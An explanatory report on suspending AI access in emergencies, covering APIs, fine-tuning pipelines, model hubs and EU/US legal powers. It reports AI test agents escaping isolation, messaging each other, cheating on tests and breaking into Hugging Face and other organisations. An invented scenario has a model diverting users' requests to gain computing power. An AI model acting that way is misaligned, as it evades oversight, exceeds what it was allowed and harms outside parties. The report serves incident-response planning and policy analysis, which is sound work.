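# Suspending fine-tuning services, API access and hosted model downloads in an AI emergency

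## How people reach an AI model and what can be withdrawn

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse further requests, but it cannot recall a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

Suspending access is one way to respond when a model turns out to be dangerous, or when people are using it to do serious harm. It seldom shuts the model off everywhere, because most models reach their users through several access channels controlled by different organisations, and one can close while the others stay open. A developer might stop customers from retraining its model, or block the accounts their software uses to call it. A download site might remove the page from which people copy it. The effect of these measures depends mostly on whether copies of the model are already outside the developer's control.

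### Weights, services and files

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A modest amount of ordinary software uses the weights to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

The developer or its cloud partners keep the weights of a closed model, and everyone else uses the model as a service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Such models are often called "open source", although *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of their developers withhold the training code and data. The missing code and data hardly matter in an emergency, because people can run the model from its weights without them.

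Businesses mostly reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. Each request comes from an account, so the provider can count, slow or refuse requests. A chat app adds a visual interface to a similar system for people who do not write software.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write notes in the hospital's format. With a closed model, the customer uploads the examples, the provider does the training, and the result stays on the provider's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware and some skill can do the training themselves. Some methods leave the original weights untouched and produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works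 only with its base model. An adapter for a closed model is therefore useless outside the provider's servers, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can use adapters made for it.

Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that this happens to closed models too when the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and that customers sometimes cause it without meaning any harm.

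People mostly get open-weight models from model hubs, sites that host model files uploaded by others. Hugging Face is the best known. A hub can delete a model's page, or it can gate the model by keeping the page online but requiring users to get approval or accept terms before downloading. Neither step affects mirrors (copies of the same files on other sites) or derivative models, which people make by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the original.

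### Which channel closes what

The table sets out the usual channels. Many models have only some of them.

| Channel | Who can close it | What stops at once | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The developer | Use through the app | API use, resellers' services, downloaded copies |
| API | The developer, for one account or for all | New requests from the blocked accounts | Use through resellers; anything the model has already produced |
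| Fine-tuning service | The company that runs it | New training jobs | Models that customers have already tuned, unless the company disables those as well |
| Cloud reseller | The reseller, or the developer where their contract allows | Use through that cloud | The developer's own API and other resellers |
| Hub download | The hub or the uploader | New downloads from that page | Mirrors, derivatives and every saved copy |
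| Local copy | Whoever holds it | Nothing, from outside | Running the model, tuning it, passing it on |

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service in 2026, apparently for ordinary product reasons. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so on 7 May. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers lose it on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. A freeze on fine-tuning therefore stops new variants but leaves existing ones running, so the provider has to disable any existing dangerous variant separately.

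A developer that wants to withdraw a function also has to know which resellers offer it. In a non-emergency example from early 2026, Microsoft told its cloud customers that they could go on fine-tuning two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and advertised itself as "the only provider" of that service from April.

Defenders can also benefit from running their own copies of open-weight models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's responders used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that they first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, which refused the requests because they contained real attack commands and so looked like an attack. The responders completed the analysis on their own copy of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer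 Z.AI. No provider had set out to cut off Hugging Face, but anyone planning to tighten API access in a crisis should expect to lock out some of the people responding to it.

A public download is the only channel a developer cannot reverse, so the order in which it opens its channels matters. If a problem turns up while a model is available only through an API, the developer can still act on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI released a later model, GLM-5.3, in steps. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened broader access and the API, and it released the weights last. Z.AI wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so this is the developer's own account.

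### Three kinds of emergency

The right channel to close depends on where the harm is coming from.

Customers may misuse a model that works as designed, for instance to run cyberattacks. Blocking only the accounts responsible can be enough if the provider can identify them. If it can't, because there are too many or they are too well disguised, it has to restrict whole groups of users or a whole function.

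A release may be defective, so that people with ordinary intentions get harmful results. Banning customers does not help, because the fault is in the model. The provider has to repair the model, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. The provider of a closed model can do this for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

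The last possibility is that the model itself pursues harmful aims, possibly without any customer's involvement. Researchers usually discuss this as loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

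The break-in at Hugging Face is the nearest real example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to OpenAI's own models, which got around their isolation during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into outside systems as well as some of OpenAI's own. It is debatable whether these models had "harmful aims", since OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to cheating on the test and persisting at tasks that looked impossible. But they were taking dangerous actions that no human had directed. The model mainly responsible had never been on sale, so there was no customer access to withdraw. OpenAI (2026) deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

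Closing channels can also come too late in such a case. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Suspending an API or a fine-tuning service can only be part of the response to the first kind, while the provider's commands still work.

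An incident may involve both misuse and a defect. For example, a flaw in a model's safeguards may go unnoticed until customers exploit it. The provider may then need to block accounts in the first hour and withdraw the model in the second.

### Graded withdrawal

The early statement of how a developer might do all this is O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity and sorted the available measures into five classes:

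- restrictions on users, such as blocking certain accounts or admitting only an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour
- restrictions on capabilities or features, which include removing customers' ability to fine-tune and retracting particular tuned models
- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other tools
- shutdown, which runs from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it

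A developer can combine these. It might keep fine-tuning open to outside auditors, say, and close it to everyone else.

The case for graded measures is largely about incentives. Shutting down a widely used model breaks the products customers have built on it, may send those customers to a competitor, and in some industries could lead to deaths. A company that can only shut the model down completely will therefore be slow to act, while smaller steps are easier to take on incomplete evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for drastic measures, partly because staff start to ignore alarms after repeated false ones.

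Their process has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Much of the difficulty is in preparation, when the developer has to decide what evidence triggers which measure, who may give the order, and which measures should be automatic. It also has to agree on fallbacks, such as an older model or human operators, with customers whose services people depend on, and include the right to interrupt service in its contracts.

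An invented scenario shows how the stages work. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions in about 15 per cent of cases. This exceeds an automatic limit of 3 per cent unsatisfactory answers, which closes the API to all but a short list of essential customers. Those customers keep getting the strange answers, which the night team can study. By five o'clock the team has found that somebody is tampering with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down. The team later learns that the model itself had been diverting other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. The company then cancels its planned fine-tuning runs and does not fall back on earlier models until it has checked them for the same tendency.

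The evidence behind O'Brien and colleagues' framework was thin in 2023. The real shutdowns it cites are those of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot pulled after 16 hours for toxic output, and Galactica, a Meta model pulled after three days for inventing facts. As they acknowledge, neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They also left out open-weight models, reasoning that nobody could enforce most of these restrictions once the weights were public.

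Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged releases in six levels from fully closed to fully open. Two years later, *Beyond Release* argued that knowing a component is available is not enough to tell who can use it, and proposed also looking at the resources a model needs, how easy it is to operate, and how useful it is for the task. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more at early 2025 prices. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, could run on a personal computer. People without the hardware have to rent it or use a company that hosts the model, and those companies can refuse. Deleting the weights from a hub can also put them out of some people's reach, although it does not recall copies already downloaded.

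Tse and colleagues agree that once a model's weights are released, the main remaining points of control are download platforms and the companies running open-weight models. It is less clear how reassuring this is, because they also describe how that control can fail. A professional team strips the safeguards from a model and uploads the result, and ordinary users can then run it without special skill.

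On incident response, later work has mostly found that the hard decisions are still open. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and asked developers for escalation procedures, regular exercises, and containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that includes reduced access, a return to an earlier version and, as a last resort, full removal from the market. The reviewers complained that it did not spell out what would trigger removal. In July 2026, nearly three years after *Deployment Corrections*, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) was still listing playbooks on when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke API access or roll back a model among the things the field needed to produce. Developers have had the list of tools for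 some time. What they mostly lack is a tested rule for picking one up. (Who has the legal power to order a closure is a separate matter.)

### Speed, reach and evasion

Three measures make it possible to compare one closure with another.

Speed is the time from warning to closure, but it can be hard to decide when the warning came. When OpenAI's test agents escaped, a security alert on 19 July 2026 set off an investigation, and staff began stopping the test runs the same day. But OpenAI also reports that in late May an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The response therefore began within a day of the alert, but about seven weeks after the first observation. The longer figure is usually more informative, because it includes the time an organisation spends not understanding what it has seen. For routine retirements of its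 main models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice, except where safety requires something faster.

Reach is the share of use that a closure affects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles 100 requests a minute: 60 through the app, 30 through the API and 10 through a reseller. Closing the API would reach 30 per cent of all use, but if all the harmful requests were coming through the API, it would reach 100 per cent of harmful use. It helps to keep the two figures separate, since the closure is meant to affect harmful use, and its reach over all use is a rough measure of the disruption it causes.

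Evasion is the use that people regain by other routes. If 12 of those 30 requests a minute reappear at the reseller, evasion is 40 per cent and the closure has removed only 18 requests a minute. Some evasion is residual access, meaning use of the same model through a channel or copy that remains. The rest is substitution, where users move to another model. How much substitution matters depends on the kind of emergency. Moving users to a sound model solves the problem if the emergency is a defective model, but not if it is a group of criminals who can continue their activity with the new one.

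The reliability of the figures varies by channel. A provider can count the requests it refuses and a hub can count downloads, but nobody can count what happens on private machines. Any figure for evasion with open-weight models is therefore an estimate, and probably a low one, because the people with the most to hide are the least likely to be counted.

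## Deciding which channel to close and who can order it

Speed, reach and evasion describe a closure once it has happened. Beforehand somebody has to choose a channel, and the choice comes down to four questions:

1. Which channel carries the danger?
2. Who controls that channel?
3. What would its users turn to instead?
4. What harm would the closure itself do?

These questions are best asked in this order. A developer that starts with the second will tend to close whichever channel it controls, whether or not the harm comes through it, and one that starts with the fourth will find reasons to wait.

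### An invented incident

Suppose a developer releases a new closed model on a Monday. By Wednesday evening, its staff have confirmed that the model will give working instructions for attacking the controls of a water-treatment plant. Customers can reach the model through the developer's API, its fine-tuning service, or a cloud reseller that offers an API but no fine-tuning. Nobody outside these two companies has the weights.

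To find out which channel carries the danger, the staff send the same 1,000 test requests to the ordinary model and to a copy they have tuned on a few hundred harmless-looking examples. The ordinary model helps with 20 of them and the tuned copy with 700. The staff also search their logs and ask the reseller to search its own. Together they find about 100 dangerous answers a day: 80 from models that customers have tuned, 15 from the ordinary model on the developer's API, and 5 through the reseller. The staff need the test results as well as the logs, because logs show only what people have done so far. A channel with clean logs on Wednesday may be producing dangerous answers by Friday, once more people learn how to get them.

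The developer controls its API and fine-tuning service, so it can close either one that night without asking anyone. The reseller runs the model on its own machines, so whether the developer can make the reseller stop depends on their contract and on whether anyone there answers the phone at eleven at night.

Most customers who lost the new model would go back to the previous version, which is fine as long as that version passes the same 1,000 tests. People looking for attack instructions might instead keep rephrasing their requests to the ordinary model until something works, or open an account with the reseller. The staff should check early whether a freely downloadable model already gives equally good instructions, because closing these channels would then achieve very little. In this scenario no such model exists. If the developer had published the weights on Monday, though, closing the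 service would mainly stop people who could not do the tuning themselves.

The last question is about everyone else. The model handles a million ordinary requests a day, and each further step affects more of them.

| Step, added to those above it | Dangerous answers stopped per day, in total | Ordinary requests newly affected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new fine-tuning jobs | 0 | None, though new projects have to wait |
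| Disable the models customers have already tuned | 80 | 50,000 lose their model |
| Return the developer's API to the previous version | 95 | 800,000 get an older model |
| Get the reseller to do the same | 100 | 150,000 get an older model |

These figures do not account for evasion. Disabling the tuned models stops 80 per cent of the dangerous answers while disrupting only 5 per cent of ordinary traffic. If a quarter of those answers then reappear through the ordinary model, the reduction falls to 60 per cent and the case for the next step gets stronger.

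The averages also don't show how a shutdown would affect individual customers. A hospital might use one of the tuned models to sort urgent messages, and losing access without warning could hurt patients. The staff could test that model by hand and leave it running if it passes, but every exemption takes time and might be a mistake.

A sensible developer would probably disable the tuned models at once, apart from the hospital's, and call the reseller while its staff test the older version. Moving the whole API back is a harder decision, because it would downgrade 800,000 requests a day to stop 15 answers. That is probably worth it when the answers concern attacks on a water supply, but it would not be if they were only insulting poems. The four questions help set out the options, but somebody still has to judge how bad one dangerous answer is.

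### Closures that need no official

Most closures start with a private company, because private companies run the channels.

A developer's power over its API comes mainly from its terms of service, which normally let it suspend customers who break its rules. A defective model is a harder case, because the customers have done nothing wrong and may have paid for a service they can no longer use. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted developers to write a right to interrupt service into their contracts in advance.

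A cloud reseller has contracts with both the developer and its own customers. It can usually stop offering a model on its own initiative, even if the developer wants it to continue. It is less certain that the developer can make the reseller stop. Unless their contract gives the developer a right to emergency suspension, the developer can only ask the reseller to stop offering the model.

A model hub can remove a file that breaks its content policy, even if the file is legal and the uploader does not agree. This gives hubs considerable discretion over dangerous but lawful models.

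A copyright holder can notify a host that an infringing copy is on its service, as Meta did after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Copyright notices suit leaks better than other emergencies. The sender must own the rights, and whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled. A developer that released its model under a licence allowing copying has little basis for objecting to copies.

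All of these parties may act, but in most cases none of them has to. Only a court or a regulator can force a closure. A court can order a company within its jurisdiction to stop, usually after someone with a legal claim requests the order and shows that the matter is urgent. Regulators can act on their own initiative, but only with the powers legislation gives them.

### Official orders to withdraw a model

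In the European Union, the main power belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, under the AI Act. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the provider of such a model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

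The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available.

It is not entirely clear what "withdraw" and "recall" mean for a model. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure aiming to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions cover AI *systems*, meaning working products such as chat apps, while Article 93 applies the words to *models*. The natural reading is that the definitions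 carry over to models.

On that reading, a developer withdraws a closed model by refusing new customers and recalls it by cutting off existing ones. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would mean taking down the download page, and recall would mean getting back or disabling copies on other people's computers, which the developer cannot do. Since the definition covers measures "aiming" at that result, a public appeal to delete the files might technically count, but the Commission probably would not be satisfied with one in an emergency. The rules can also cover free releases, because Article 3 counts supply in the course of a commercial activity as making a model available, whether or not anybody pays. A hobbyist's mirror may not count as commercial activity.

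The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended large parts of the Act. It did not change Article 93, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, an annotated copy of the amended law, shows no change to the two definitions either.

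The Omnibus did give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order their withdrawal or recall after notifying the national authority concerned. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income on a company that ignores an order to correct a fault.

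In the water-plant incident, the legal route would depend on the channel. The Commission would use Article 93 for the model behind the API, and the AI Office would deal with the developer's own chat app. A national authority would normally handle a product that another company had built on the API. The powers over systems also apply only if the company has broken a rule, and most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

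#### How fast the Commission could act

The ordinary procedure for fining a provider is slow. The European Commission must first send preliminary findings and hear the provider's side, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to answer in writing. In an emergency, the threat of a fine only influences a company that expects to lose the case later.

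The same regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceedings. It can do this only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a finding, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act. The second condition may be easy to meet in practice, because developers of the most powerful models have a duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and a disaster in progress suggests that they did it badly.

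The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates this regulation's entry into force to 10 August 2026, so the emergency power is very new. It may also be open to challenge, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures. A provider could argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a power that the Act never granted.

The Commission would also need evidence, and it is in a stronger position to get it. It can require access to a model for evaluation, including the weights and everything the provider's own employees can see, and can have the provider switch off logging that would record what its evaluators do. But it is short of staff to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported the size of the evaluation unit just before the powers took effect.

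#### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. It reserved its formal powers, which include ordering a model's withdrawal, for cases where talking is not sufficient. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began.

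The first hard case arose when OpenAI's test agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a similar incident that summer, when one of its models reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission had still "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings might open that month or in January.

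More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the break-in, whereas OpenAI's own staff began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission doesn't need to hurry when investigating an incident that is over. But it suggests that the developer's own staff will have to act in the first hours of the next one.

Lawyers also doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's account gives the opposing view that the companies may have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. Whoever is right about fines, a power to withdraw models from the market does not cover unreleased models, which include some of the most capable.

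#### State laws in the United States

The main American state laws on advanced AI centre on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

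An official could learn from reports like these about a danger that the developer would rather have kept quiet. Having to explain itself might also push the developer to act. But a duty to report an incident doesn't require the developer to close anything, and an official who wanted a model withdrawn would need an express power to order it or the help of a court. Even the New York deadline is long for an emergency like the water-plant incident, where 300 dangerous answers would have gone out in 72 hours.

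### Notices to hosting services

A hub is usually not the provider of the models it hosts, so a request under Article 93 would go to the developer, not the hub. The Digital Services Act is the more relevant EU law for hubs, since it covers online services, including those that store material for their users.

*Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires a hosting service to give any person or organisation an easy electronic way to report material they consider illegal. The notice must be precise and give reasons. It normally includes the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes it is accurate.

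A notice can expose a host to liability without compelling it to delete anything. Hosts are generally not liable for illegal material they do not know about, but they can become liable if they know about it and fail to act promptly. Under Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, another copy of the law, a notice counts as knowledge when a diligent host can see from it that the material is illegal "without a detailed legal examination".

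That condition matters a great deal for AI models. Suppose somebody uploads an open-weight model tuned to attack water plants, and a security researcher reports it. The hub can see that the file is dangerous, but whether it is illegal may depend on what the uploader intended and which country's criminal law applies. The notice might therefore create no legal pressure on the hub, which would have to rely on its own content policy.

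Some cases are becoming easier to decide. Since 2 December 2026, under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act has banned the marketing of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If an uploader openly advertises a tool for undressing people in photographs, a host should be able to recognise the problem without legal advice. But the ban applies to AI systems, so a host might still be unsure whether it covers a file of weights alone.

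A hub that removes a model has to give the uploader a clear and specific statement of reasons, whether the model was illegal or broke the hub's own terms. It doesn't need the uploader's consent first, so the requirement should not slow an emergency closure much. CRC's *Obligations for providers of hosting services*, guidance from Bulgaria's communications regulator, adds that hosts must report every year how many notices they received and what they did about them. Those reports could eventually show how often hubs take down models after a notice, if hubs count models separately from other content.

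### The DeepSeek app in Italy and Germany

In 2025, two European regulators acted against the chat app of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model. They acted over personal data rather than dangerous capabilities, but the cases show which channels an official action closes when a company both runs a service and gives away its model weights.

Millions of people downloaded the DeepSeek app within days of its release. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which had restricted ChatGPT in 2023, asked the two companies behind the app how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered them to limit "definitively" their processing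 of the personal data of people in Italy. The order was in effect a ban, and it applied from the moment they received it.

The Garante went from first question to order in two days, partly because data protection law allowed it to act urgently and finish its investigation afterwards. Most of the faults were also visible without testing the model. The privacy policy was only in English and stated that DeepSeek stored the data in China, and the companies had appointed no representative in the EU. A regulator that first had to show that a model gives dangerous help could not expect to move this quickly.

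The closure was quick but incomplete. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores because the companies had withdrawn it before any order existed. The website was still up, and people who already had accounts could log in as usual. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but it said this was because of attacks on its service. Removing an app from a store also does not delete it from phones. To cut off existing users, the Garante had to rely on two companies in China to obey its order under threat of fines and criminal penalties, although they denied that it had any authority over them.

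The Garante's order did not mention the downloadable weights, although Datenschutz-Notizen, a German privacy site, pointed out that anyone was free to use and modify DeepSeek's model and code. The omission hardly mattered for the Garante's purposes, because it was worried about data going to DeepSeek, and someone who runs the model on their own computer sends none. If the worry had been that the model helped criminals, the same order would have left them the downloadable weights, the most useful channel for them.

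Germany took longer to act. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek either to remove its apps from the German app stores or to make its data transfers to China lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June, 52 days later, the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act.

Going to the app stores made practical sense because they controlled the channel and had European subsidiaries that a regulator could reach, but it left the decision to them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes Apple and Google judges of complicated data protection disputes, and that non-binding notices could make an app "illegal" in one EU country and acceptable in another.

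The objection has some force here. Deciding whether a transfer of data to China is lawful seems to require a detailed legal examination, so the notices may not have given the stores the knowledge that creates liability. But the stores did not have to work this out from scratch, because the responsible authority had already examined the transfers and found them unlawful. An app store that receives such a finding is better placed to judge whether something is unlawful than a hub that receives an email raising concerns about a file of weights.

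## Closing a fine-tuning service step by step

In the water-plant incident, refusing new fine-tuning jobs stopped none of the dangerous answers, because most of them came from models customers had already fine-tuned. A fine-tuning job passes through several stages on the provider's computers, and the provider has to stop something different at each stage. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, run these stages similarly.

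### The path of a fine-tuning job

The customer first uploads a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The file is small and the customer can easily keep a copy, so a suspension doesn't stop anyone from trying the same training elsewhere.

The provider then screens the file. Microsoft checks it for harmful content such as hate, self-harm and violence, and fails the job if the content is too severe. OpenAI also screens files, but in a forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that it had rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. If that is right, a provider that tightens its screening in an emergency should check that the change applies to every base model. Tighter screening also doesn't affect files that have already passed.

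An accepted job joins a queue, but it may not stay there long. In a job log that a customer posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, training began ten seconds after the job was created, and the finished model appeared 47 minutes later. A provider that only clears its queue might stop almost no jobs, while those already running go on producing new models for an hour or more.

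OpenAI's *Jobs* lists six states for a job: validating files, queued, running, succeeded, failed and cancelled. Customers can cancel a job, or pause it and resume it later. Cancelling is safer in an emergency. When a customer pauses a running job on Azure, Microsoft creates a checkpoint, a working version of the model at that point in training. The customer can use the checkpoint once it passes the safety tests, so pausing every job could give customers usable models that are only partly trained. Azure's cheapest training tier, which uses idle computers, may also interrupt jobs and resume them automatically, so a job that seems to have stopped may start again.

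Checkpoints also add to the number of models the provider has to disable. OpenAI makes one after each full pass through the examples and keeps the last three, and Azure also keeps the three most recent versions. If a provider disabled only the final models from a hypothetical 4,000 jobs, as many as 8,000 earlier versions could still work.

After training, the provider tests the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harmful output, each with its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks any model that fails too many tests in one category. A provider could use the same control to hold back every new model during an emergency. In the posted job log, the evaluation broke down three times and the job failed, which suggests that a technical fault blocks a model rather than releasing it untested. According to Peng, Allard and Heidel, OpenAI also runs automated safety tests on tuned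 models continuously, so a model that passed at first may be flagged later.

The last stages are storage and serving. At OpenAI, the customer receives a name for the tuned model and uses that name in API requests. Azure stores the tuned model free of charge until the customer deploys it by starting a copy that can answer requests. Customers can also have a model deployed automatically as soon as training succeeds. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without use but keeps the stored model, which the customer can redeploy at any time.

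| Stage | What the provider can stop | What continues if it stops only this |
|---|---|---|
| Upload and screening | New training files | Jobs using files it has already accepted |
| Queue | Jobs waiting to start | Running jobs |
| Training | Running jobs | Checkpoints and models from finished jobs |
| Evaluation | New models that have not yet passed | Models that passed earlier |
| Storage | New deployments and copies | Deployments already answering requests |
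| Serving | Requests to tuned models | Training, and any copies outside the service |

### Models that outlast the service

A ban on new jobs applies to the first rows of this table, but the use of existing tuned models is in the last row. These models may have many users. In an early announcement, OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

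OpenAI and Microsoft both accept a tuned model as the starting point for another fine-tuning job. If staff removed only the base models from the list of choices, customers might still be able to train their existing tuned models further.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows how long fine-tuned models can remain available after a company stops new fine-tuning. In August 2024, OpenAI announced that it would stop letting customers fine-tune two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, on 28 October that year. It kept the existing fine-tuned versions available and later scheduled their removal for 23 October 2026, almost two years after new fine-tuning ended.

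Retiring a base model for ordinary customers does not always shut down the versions tuned from it, so staff need to check both. When OpenAI retired two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, it kept the models that customers had tuned from them. Under its current rule, tuned models stop when the base model does.

The following table gives OpenAI's main closures affecting fine-tuning. They are all routine product retirements.

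| Announced | What OpenAI closed | Notice | Existing tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Its original fine-tuning API | 4½ months | Stopped on the same day; customers had to train new ones |
| November 2023 | Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 months | Kept working |
| August 2024 | New tuning of babbage-002 and davinci-002 | 2 months | Kept working |
| April 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-4 and several other older models | 6 months | Due to stop on 23 October 2026 |
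| May 2026 | Its self-serve fine-tuning service | None for newcomers, 8 months for active customers | Keep working until the base model retires |

The closure of the original API is the closest to what an emergency would require, because OpenAI ended the training service and the tuned models together. The closure took four and a half months because OpenAI was giving customers time to move, so it doesn't show how fast OpenAI could have done it.

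OpenAI began winding down its fine-tuning service in May 2026 for commercial reasons, not in response to an emergency. It closed the service to newcomers first and is closing it to active customers last. In an emergency involving misuse of tuned models, this would be the wrong order, because the active customers are the ones who have those models.

Most of the remaining tuned models will be shut down soon after customers lose the ability to create fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each, along with every model customers have tuned from them. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI announced these shutdowns only three months ahead, although the models seem to be among those for which it promises six months' notice.

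Microsoft is keeping the same models for longer. Its timetable allows existing customers to go on tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Azure until at least April 2027 and to run their tuned models until October. The two companies' closures are more than eight months apart, which is harmless in a commercial retirement but might not be in an emergency.

OpenAI and Microsoft have both reserved the right to move faster than they do in routine retirements. OpenAI then promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible, and Microsoft can order an "emergency retirement" of a model with compliance or security problems. Neither company commits to a time limit for completing the closure, and one can't be inferred from the routine retirements.

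### Tuned models that customers can take away

Everything so far assumes that the tuned model stays on the provider's machines. Peng and colleagues told customers that tuned models remain "entirely under your control", which is true only in the sense that the customer decides what to train and who in the organisation may use it. OpenAI has the file and can switch the model off.

Azure customers can copy their tuned models more freely, for example to another region or another organisation's account, but the copies still run on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft says it uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which produces an adapter, so a stolen adapter file would be useless without the base model.

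Some companies that fine-tune open-weight models let customers download the result. Closing such a service stops further training, but customers who have already downloaded an adapter can keep using it. To prevent this, the provider has to act before the download, in practice at the evaluation stage or earlier.

Withholding the adapter is less effective when the base model is open-weight, because the customer can repeat the training elsewhere. Microsoft has added open-weight models such as Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to its fine-tuning service. If it disables a customer's tuned version of one of these, the customer still has the training examples and can tune the same base model again on rented hardware. That would take some money and perhaps a few days. With a closed model, the customer would need another company that offers tuning of that same model, and there may be only one or none.

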